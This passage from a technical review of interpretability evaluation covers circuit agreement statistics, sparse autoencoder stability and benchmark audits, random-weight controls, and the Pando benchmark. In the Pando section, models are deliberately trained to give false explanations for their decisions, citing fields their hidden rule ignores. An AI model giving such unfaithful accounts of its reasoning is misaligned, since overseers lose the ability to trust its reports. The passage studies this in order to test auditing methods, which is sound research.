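| Average circuit accuracy | 88–96% (four larger models) | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong | 78–93% | 60% |
| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15–0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The two studies hardly conflict on this measure. The June study treats its 78–93% agreement as support for its conclusion, but circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree about as often. Two such circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of prompts, and at 96% accuracy they would agree on 92%. There is therefore little sign that the June circuits fail on the same prompts, although they mostly succeed on the same task.

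But a kappa near zero doesn't show that the circuits use different mechanisms. In the June study's largest model, the circuits are wrong on about 12% of prompts and the full model on 2%, so most of the circuits' mistakes come from ablating the rest of the model. Ablation could disrupt two circuits on different prompts even if they carry out the same computation.

How the studies pair prompts may also affect kappa. Oddly, the June circuits have a lower kappa within a band than between bands. Pairs within a band come from different sets of prompts. If the researchers scored each circuit on its own set and compared the results, they were comparing results on unrelated prompts, and even two identical circuits would get a kappa near zero. *Explanation Multiplicity* reuses the June study's measures, and its random seeds also select different prompts. It doesn't say whether both circuits in a pair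 were scored on the same prompts.

Many of the August circuits also barely work. A third of them have only 10 connections, and accuracy at the low end is 51%. If a correct answer means preferring the right one of the two names, 51% is about chance, and circuits that perform at chance are not rival mechanisms. Poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, however, because kappa stays below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reaches 95%.

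Both studies can be right about their own circuits. The June circuits come from one search method with one kind of ablation, and they seem to differ mainly in which of several interchangeable connections the search happened to keep. The August circuits come from analyses that use different kinds of ablation, which Miller and colleagues argue test different things about the model, so there is less reason to expect these circuits to be equivalent.

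The June study gives good evidence that Pythia copies rare and common words in the same way, but not that its circuits match prompt by prompt. The August study makes a good case that reasonable analysts would file contradictory statements, but offers weak evidence that the underlying mechanisms differ. A better test would run all the August circuits with at least 90% accuracy on the same prompts, with the same ablation, and compare their outputs with each other and with the full model's. This would show whether the circuits differ in more than their random failures.

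### Features across training runs

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that SAEs trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features when only the random seed changes. To measure this for individual features, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

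Removing the unstable features worsened the reconstruction, and the model's predictions from it, much less than removing stable ones did. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely they are active (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

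Together, the unstable features still occupy a region of activation space that stays much the same from run to run, while the individual directions within it change. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional region with three directions at right angles, and another might use a different set that includes a direction pointing equally between the first three. This direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as a new feature even though both SAEs cover the same region. A claim about a single feature in such a region therefore depends on the seed.

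In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as matched only if it paired with the same counterpart by both encoder direction and decoder direction, with a similarity above 0.7 in each case. The table gives the results for two types of SAE on Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters).

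| Training activations | Features matched, BatchTopK | Features matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the full-data SAE, and at 25 million it was very close. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct nearly equally well even when most of their features don't match, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence for any particular feature.

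These figures use a stricter matching rule and different models, so they are not comparable with the 75% above. Interpreting the 29% also requires knowing how well two SAEs trained on all 500 million activations match each other, since changing the seed alone can reduce matching.

Looser matching can overstate agreement. For two thirds of the BatchTopK features at 5 million activations, both comparisons picked the same counterpart, but it was often a poor match that was only better than the other candidates. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the smaller run's feature responded to medical words, while its match in the full run responded to mathematics, code and formatting.

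### What disagreement can refute

Disagreement counts most against claims that a circuit is unique. If two different circuits pass the same test equally well, as in the toy networks, they refute that claim, and any connection missing from at least one of them is unnecessary for passing that test. When two methods give conflicting answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the methods answer different questions, a difference between their results refutes neither.

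Keeping only the parts that every run agrees on can discard parts the circuit needs. In the June study, the connections found in all five conditions in the largest Pythia model gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it. A majority vote can fail too. Suppose a step can go through any one of three connections and each search keeps one of them at random. Each connection then appears in only a third of the runs, so a majority vote will usually drop all three and lose a step that every run had found.

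Repeating a run cannot reveal a bias that affects every run in the same way. Comparing different methods is more informative, provided that their errors differ. The random-weight control can catch a shared bias that comes purely from the methods, because methods with such a bias would agree just as closely on an untrained network. But methods that pass this control could still all miss the same thing, such as a backup pathway.

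## Sparse autoencoder scores checked against known features and random controls

Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the features a model uses. Nobody has a list of those features for a language model, so researchers rely on proxy scores. Several groups have tested these scores, either on artificial data with known features or against controls in which some part is random.

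### What the training rewards

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector *x* and computes how active each learned feature is. The decoder then adds up the features' directions in those amounts:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each learned feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. The function *f* sets most entries of *z* to zero. The classic training loss is

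$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the total activity multiplied by a constant λ. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.2, 1.6). Activities of 1 and 2 reproduce it exactly, with a total activity of 3. Using only the second feature, with an activity of 2.6, leaves an error of 0.64. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.3 with both features and 0.9 with only the second. If λ is 2, the loss is 6 with both features and 5.84 with only the second, so using one feature gives the lower loss.

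Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the *k* most active features on each input, BatchTopK keeps *k* per input on average, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained so that the first part of its feature list can reconstruct the activations without the rest.

None of these losses directly rewards finding the right features. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions of length 1. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an SAE with one learned feature for each has a total activity of 2 on a text about golden retrievers. An SAE whose "golden retriever" feature points along the sum of the two directions needs an activity of only 1.41 for the same reconstruction, so its loss is lower. Its "dog" feature is then inactive on golden retrievers, a failure researchers call absorption.

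### The stand-in scores

The simplest score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight scores in *SAEBench*, which became the standard test suite. They also released over 200 SAEs of seven designs, and found that better proxy scores did not reliably mean better practical performance.

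Sparse probing tests whether a few learned features are enough to recognize a concept. For the concept "this text is in French", it picks the *k* features whose activity best separates French texts from others, trains a small classifier on those features alone, and reports the classifier's accuracy. The original version uses 5 datasets, and a later one, sae-probes, uses 113.

To produce an automated description of a feature, a language model reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes a phrase such as "terms related to measurements". A second language model sees only this description and predicts which held-out texts activate the feature. The score is the fraction of these predictions that are correct.

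RAVEL, the set of prompts about cities that MIB also uses, tests whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing others. The experimenter replaces some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", which should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. As in MIB, an edit that has no effect scores about 0.5.

The last two scores measure the effect of removing features. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier for, say, profession, trained on data in which profession and gender always go together. It ablates the *N* learned features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's gender bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions and ablates the *N* features that matter most to one of them. The score is the damage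 to that classifier minus the average damage to the others. *N* is usually 10, but the suite reports scores for values of *N* from 2 to 500.

### Artificial activations with known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate activations from features they chose. Each of the 16,384 features is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions have to overlap. Each activation is a sum of about 34 features in varying amounts, and some features are active far more often than others.

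Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only when its parent is, just as only dogs can be golden retrievers, and its strength scales with its parent's. Two siblings can't be active at the same time. Weak correlations also make some features more likely to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use two main measures of recovery. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs learned features with known ones to maximize total cosine similarity, then averages the similarity of the pairs. It measures whether the decoder directions are right. The second, F1, measures whether a learned feature is active at the right times. Suppose a known feature is active on 100 inputs and its learned counterpart on 120, with both active on 90. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100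 = 0.9, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) = 0.82.

The benchmark's standard SAE has 4,096 features. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1 of the five designs tested, at about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the right labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information needed for a higher score was available. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the true features in fewer dimensions, this design reconstructed its inputs better but learned worse features.

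Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap on simpler data. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, and counted a known feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

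With realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. These low rates are less serious than they seem because the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, and the top 7 to 9% account for 50 to 59% of all feature activity at the frequencies used in this experiment. This reasoning doesn't apply to the result with equal frequencies, where no feature is more common than another.

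How badly SAEs fail also depends on the setup. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench with 20 active features. The average similarity between a known feature and its nearest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three designs. Chanin's SAEs on the same data, which include those three, have MCCs of 0.56 to 0.79. Differences in training and feature matching probably both contribute to the gap.

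### An audit of SAEBench

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench scores, first checking them for noise. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2, changing only the evaluation's random seed, and calculated how much two single-run scores must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise. This threshold is 0.004 for RAVEL, 0.008 for sae-probes with five features, and 0.016 for automated descriptions, on scores between 0.70 and 0.84. TPP is much noisier. With ten features removed, its score averages 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so Chanin's formula gives a threshold of 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

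#### Telling SAEs apart during training

For the second check, Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2 and scored them 28 times over 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell during training. With the usual ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, but TPP rose slightly for all four SAEs. TPP fell for all four only when 50 or more features were removed.

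If the score falls during training, that counts against the score only if training improves the features, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that. The score could plausibly be at fault, though, because a better SAE may concentrate "gender" in two or three features. Removing 500 features would then remove nearly 500 unrelated ones, which would lower the score more than it would for an SAE that spreads the concept over hundreds of features.

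Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three random seeds for each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants by clearly more than chance: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL. On many of the others, including SCR and TPP at *N* = 10, a different variant scored best with each seed.

The scores also rank SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Each correlation compares rankings of only four SAEs, and the similar ones may be too close in quality to have a true order. The 0.08 is therefore a good reason not to choose between similar SAEs by a single score, but weak evidence that the scores measure different things.

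#### Comparing scores with known features

The third check uses SynthSAEBench. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and computed artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for each. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the two recovery measures, on tasks about features common enough for the SAEs to learn.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
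|---|---|---|
| Probing for one known feature, *k* = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Probing for one known feature, *k* = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for a combination of known features, *k* = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing performs best of these scores. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is lenient because the two often move in opposite directions. In most designs, allowing more active features lowers F1 but raises MCC or leaves it unchanged. Some of these correlations may therefore reflect only how many features are active at once, and comparing SAEs of equal sparsity would be a cleaner test. Probing accuracy also saturates. When the probe uses 16 features, nearly every trained SAE recognizes single known features with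 over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs differ widely.

Eleven of the 35 trained SAEs score higher on SCR at *N* = 10 than a perfect SAE, whose features are the first 4,096 known ones. Without the perfect SAE for comparison, SCR looks acceptable at this setting. TPP at *N* = 10 doesn't track MCC on features the SAEs could learn, but it correlates at +0.42 with MCC on rare features that Chanin included as a negative control.

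Chanin recommends abandoning both scores. The evidence for this is good at large *N*, but at the usual setting it is more mixed for SCR. Part of the evidence there is that SCR's correlation with MCC ranges from +0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. But each variation has only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can easily be off by 0.5.

The table does not include automated descriptions or RAVEL. Both need real text and a real language model, so no check against known features exists for them. The evidence about these two scores comes from random controls.

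### From saliency maps to random transformers

The random control in interpretability goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test. A second test, which compared a normal classifier with one trained on shuffled labels, gave similar results.

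For some methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. After they randomized many layers, the integrated gradients map still showed a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. When they included whether each pixel counted for or against the decision, the similarity disappeared almost as soon as they began randomizing layers.

The choice of images also mattered. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check, and its maps highlighted the right object. If a picture contains only one object, a correct map and an uninformed one will both highlight it, so their similarity proves little.

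In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. But they fell to about chance in another control, which gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared.

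Random networks can get such scores because text is sparse, in that any one passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. Suppose the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the few things present and *D* holds their directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights *W* outputs *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not which things are present, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial examples that random layers with a non-linear step may also make the data look sparser, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

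A random transformer still contains the identity of the current word, and an SAE that finds this is correct. But a high description score doesn't show that the SAE has found something the model learned.

Defenders of SAEs say much the same in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One reply points out that most features from random networks respond to a single word, and that "activates on this word" is the easiest description to write and check. Another blames the evaluation methods and predicts that the features themselves are much worse on random networks. A third quotes a similar control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features responded to one word, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

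Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained models the spread grows in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In random models it tends to be lower and does not grow. They say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, and that the average description score fails to show it. A simple fix would be to compare description scores only among features with a similar spread, so that single-word features couldn't raise the average.

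The result of this control also depends on the data. In an earlier study of models trained on chess games, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the record of a game, so a random network has less structure to pass on from its input.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

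Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2 while keeping either the decoder or the encoder frozen at its random starting values. Freezing the decoder fixes what each feature contributes to the reconstruction, while freezing the encoder fixes which inputs activate each feature, apart from a threshold. In a third, "soft-frozen" control, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

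According to the paper's summary, these controls match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The control scores for descriptions and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen SAE, while the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table lists the controls separately, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing.

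| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, *k* = 1 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder fully frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fully frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

#### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

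A cosine of 0.8 sounds like a tight leash, but it isn't. Let *r* be a feature's random starting direction and *u* any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity with *r* is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its similarity with *u* is 0.6. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore end up about 30 times closer to a real feature of the model than chance would put it.

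Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with the model's features, because the chance that any of its 73,728 random starting vectors has a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 1 in 10<sup>300</sup>. This rules out an exact match, but the decoder could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with every feature.

They also tightened the limit to 0.9 and 0.95 and found that probing and RAVEL scores barely changed, which they take as a sign that the scores don't depend on learned directions. The fully frozen results suggest otherwise for RAVEL. Even at 0.95, a feature can reach a similarity of 0.31 with a direction perpendicular to its random start. Allowing that much movement raises RAVEL from 0.56 to 0.68 and explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69, so small learned changes to the decoder seem to improve both substantially. To examine these changes, one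 could subtract each feature's random start from its final direction and compare the remainder with the features of fully trained SAEs. If the remainders matched those features better than chance, the soft-frozen SAE would be a partly trained SAE and not a random control.

#### Which half each score depends on

Another weakness of the soft-frozen control is that its encoder is fully trained. Chanin tested how much this matters by shuffling the decoder directions of a published Gemma-2 SAE, so that every feature was active at the right times but contributed the wrong direction. Chanin also tested an SAE that was random throughout, with its threshold set so that the usual number of features was active.

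| SAE | Probing, *k* = 5 | Descriptions | RAVEL | SCR, *N* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Fully random | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Shuffling did not change the probing or description scores, because both depend only on when a feature is active. A control that restricts the decoder but trains the encoder is therefore a weak test of either score. The soft-frozen SAE's high description score, for example, comes from an encoder trained without restrictions.

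The frozen encoder is the right control for these two scores, and it scores lower than the trained SAE on both. Only about 30% of its features have description scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averages 0.90. On probing, it scores 0.64 and the trained SAE scores 0.72. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the frozen encoder still gets over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which is a lot for random directions. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by accident.

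RAVEL scores depend on the decoder as well as the encoder, so both fully frozen controls are informative. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. SAEs with a frozen decoder score only slightly higher, at 0.56, and those with a frozen encoder score 0.64. The same comparison is nearly useless in a later layer of Gemma-2 and in Llama-3 (8 billion parameters). Fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so frozen ones can come close even if their edits do nothing.

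When the frozen decoder's directions are drawn to resemble real activations, its explained variance rises to 0.57 and its probing score to 0.69, but its RAVEL score stays at 0.55. Across both models and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs scored significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. These comparisons used only three seeds each.

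It is therefore too strong to say that the fully frozen controls match trained SAEs. The scores do respond to training, as Chanin's fully random SAE also shows. But random parts account for a large share of some scores, and papers on new SAE designs often report small gains. A gain of 0.02 on probing means little when a random encoder scores only 0.08 lower. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen controls alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each score separately. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

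### Testing a method on data that share its assumption

SynthSAEBench makes every activation a sparse sum of fixed directions, the same form as an SAE's output. This seems circular because language models may not store information that way, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the benchmark as a lower bound. If SAEs fail on data that fit their assumption perfectly, a wrong assumption can't explain the failure, and there is little reason to expect better results on a language model.

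Gupta and colleagues made the same argument for planted circuits, and in both cases it holds only if the cause of the failure also exists in real models. Real models probably do have hierarchy and overlapping directions, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right amount of either, or the right number of features. They also deliberately use SAEs that are too small, with 4,096 features for 16,384 known ones, which makes them more likely to blend features. They consider this realistic because a language model probably has more features than any SAE.

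Success on such data is harder to interpret than failure, because it would show only that an SAE can separate features mixed in this particular way. If a language model instead stores numbers on a helix, as some researchers have reported, an SAE might cover the curve with a dozen directions, each active for a narrow range of numbers. Each direction could have an accurate description and a good probing score without being the variable the model uses.

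Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their data are realistic because they reproduce patterns seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good features but reconstruct poorly, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but have poor features. But the evidence for these patterns in language models comes partly from SAEBench, which Chanin then used SynthSAEBench to audit. If each benchmark is used as evidence for the other, an error common to both could go unnoticed.

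*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary classifiers built on a language model's activations, using scarce data, noisy labels and shifted inputs. This comparison doesn't require a list of true features, because the labels come from the task. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE classifiers did worse, as they also do on SynthSAEBench.

The TopK results are the most direct evidence on whether success with known features carries over. TopK recovered nearly all the features in the simplest artificial data, but on Gemma-2 its frozen versions scored about as close to the trained version as frozen versions of other designs did to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's success was an artifact of the simplified data doesn't follow from their evidence. If the scores used on Gemma-2 can't show whether an SAE has found the true features,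 as they argue, then TopK could be finding more of them there without scoring any better.

Researchers can test SAEs on activations from a real model by using a task whose relevant concepts they already know. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* proposes computing a reference set of features from labels for those concepts and comparing SAEs with it. For IOI, the labels might say which names appear and in what order. Because the activations are real, researchers don't have to guess how the model mixes its features. But they still have to choose the concepts, and an SAE that correctly split one of them in two would score lower than it should.

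One could directly test the shared assumption that features are straight directions by generating artificial activations with some variables stored on curves and checking whether the stand-in scores stay high. If they did, high scores on a language model would be no evidence that its features are straight directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to SynthSAEBench, but warn that it is hard to say what a correct SAE would look like on such data.

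## Pando: predicting the decisions of models trained on hidden rules

Another way to score an interpretability method is to test whether its output helps someone predict what a model will do. *Pando*, a benchmark that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with models that each follow a decision rule the researchers planted. A language-model agent sees ten of a model's decisions and has to predict others, with or without the output of one interpretability method.

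### A hidden rule about cars

The models answer yes or no in three settings: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a movie, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Every input has ten fields. For cars, five fields have two possible values (brand, color, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, number of seats and price).

The rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A tree of depth 1 has one test, such as whether the car is used. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields and has 15 tests, because the cutoff for one field can depend on the results of earlier tests. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) on 100,000 examples of each rule. They kept a model only if it followed its rule more than 95% of the time on prompts in a format not used in training.

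*Pando* also controls how the models explain their answers. In one example, the rule gives "yes" because oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A model trained on true explanations learns to give those three reasons after its answer. A model trained on false explanations learns to give the same answer but cite three fields that its rule ignores, such as the user's trust score. A third group learns only to answer yes or no. There are 20 models for each combination of depth, setting and type of explanation, or 720 in all.

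For each model, GPT-5.1 receives the ten decisions and one method's output on those ten inputs, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The score is the share of those 90 inputs on which GPT-4.1's prediction matches the model's decision.

One model answers yes or no about cars using a rule that depends only on miles per gallon. In the ten examples, it outputs "yes" for cars that get 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon and "no" for cars that get 35 or more. RelP, a gradient method, scores how much each field contributes to the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". For the car that gets 35, miles per gallon scores 43.1 and horsepower is second at 17.0. Averaged over the ten cars, the scores are 20.7 and 9.8. GPT-5.1 concludes that the model outputs "yes" if the car gets at most 32 miles per gallon. That rule predicts "yes" for a 2019 Toyota that gets 25.

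This rule predicts 97% of the held-out decisions. The examples are consistent with any cutoff from 30 to 34, so a few errors near the boundary are to be expected. (The example comes from a later version of the agent, which also saw short explanations from the model, some of which the agent had begun, and a list of simple candidate rules.)

GPT-5.1 could probably have found this rule without help, because miles per gallon is the only field that sorts all ten cars correctly with a single test.

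### When asking would have been enough

The agent can get some models to reveal their rule by starting an answer with "yes, because". A model trained on true explanations then names the fields and cutoffs behind its decision. A model trained only to answer yes or no often adds nothing or gives a reason only weakly related to its rule. The car model above, for example, added nothing for the car with 30 miles per gallon.

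If an auditor uses an interpretability tool while also chatting with a model that explains itself truthfully, the tool might get credit for finding a rule that the auditor could have learned just by asking. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To avoid it, they give every method the same ten inputs and vary whether asking the model is informative, useless or misleading.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information, then

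$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The last term, *I*, is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much information the tool's output adds about the decision, on average, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new input already provide. It is measured in nats, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats. A tool that adds no information can't raise accuracy, and one that adds 0.02 nats can raise it by at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

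The proof uses the fact that the best predictor always guesses the more likely answer. The tool can therefore raise accuracy by at most the amount it shifts the probability of "yes", and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the average shift for a given amount of information.

Suppose the examples leave a decision at 50–50, and the tool moves the probability of "yes" to 60% or 40%, equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60% and the tool adds 0.0201 nats, so the limit is almost exact. But if "yes" was already 60% likely and the tool moves it to 70% or 50%, equally often, the tool adds about 0.021 nats without improving accuracy, because "yes" is still at least as good a guess as "no" at either probability.

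The limit applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. A tool could help GPT-5.1 without adding any information, by drawing attention to a pattern already in the ten examples.

### What helped and what didn't

The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions predicted correctly, averaged over the three settings and all four depths. The logit lens converts each layer's activations into the words they make most likely. Circuit tracing draws a graph of which learned features influence which others.

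| What the agent sees besides the examples | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Tree search, no language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

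Asking the model to explain itself works at least as well as any internal method when its explanations are true, but slightly worse than relying on the examples alone when they are false. In the two conditions without true explanations, the gradient methods score roughly 3 to 5 points above the examples alone, while SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing range from 1.7 points below to 0.5 above.

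The published 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so some of them overlap. But all the methods are tested on the same models and examples, and much of the uncertainty comes from some rules being harder than others, so comparing the methods model by model would be more precise. RelP also scores higher than using the examples alone in all three settings, so its advantage is unlikely to be a fluke.

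The depth of the hidden rule affects accuracy more than the choice of method does. Every language model agent scores above 92% on rules of depth 1, and they all score between 56% and 61% at depth 4. A depth-4 tree has 16 possible endpoints, so ten examples can't cover them all. RelP still helps the agent name the right fields at this depth, with an average F1 of 57% compared with 34% from the examples alone, but the agent can't get the cutoffs from the fields alone. RelP's lead in accuracy is largest when the agent sees few examples, at about 10 points with three.

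The tree search result in the last row of the table makes the gradient results less impressive. Tree search generates 200,000 random trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and predicts by a vote of the rest. It uses nothing from inside the model, yet it comes within 1 point of ordinary gradients when there are no explanations and beats them when the explanations are false. With false explanations it scores 78.5, against 78.7 for RelP. So GPT-5.1 does not get everything it could out of the examples, and gradients may help partly by making up for this.

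Tree search has an unfair advantage because it correctly assumes that the rule is a tree of depth 4 or less. It is also worse at identifying the right fields, with an F1 of 68% compared with 78% for RelP without explanations. RelP therefore seems to provide some information that the examples don't. Using RelP's scores to weight the votes in the tree search would show how much this information helps a predictor that already uses the examples well.

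### Whether a field is there and whether it matters

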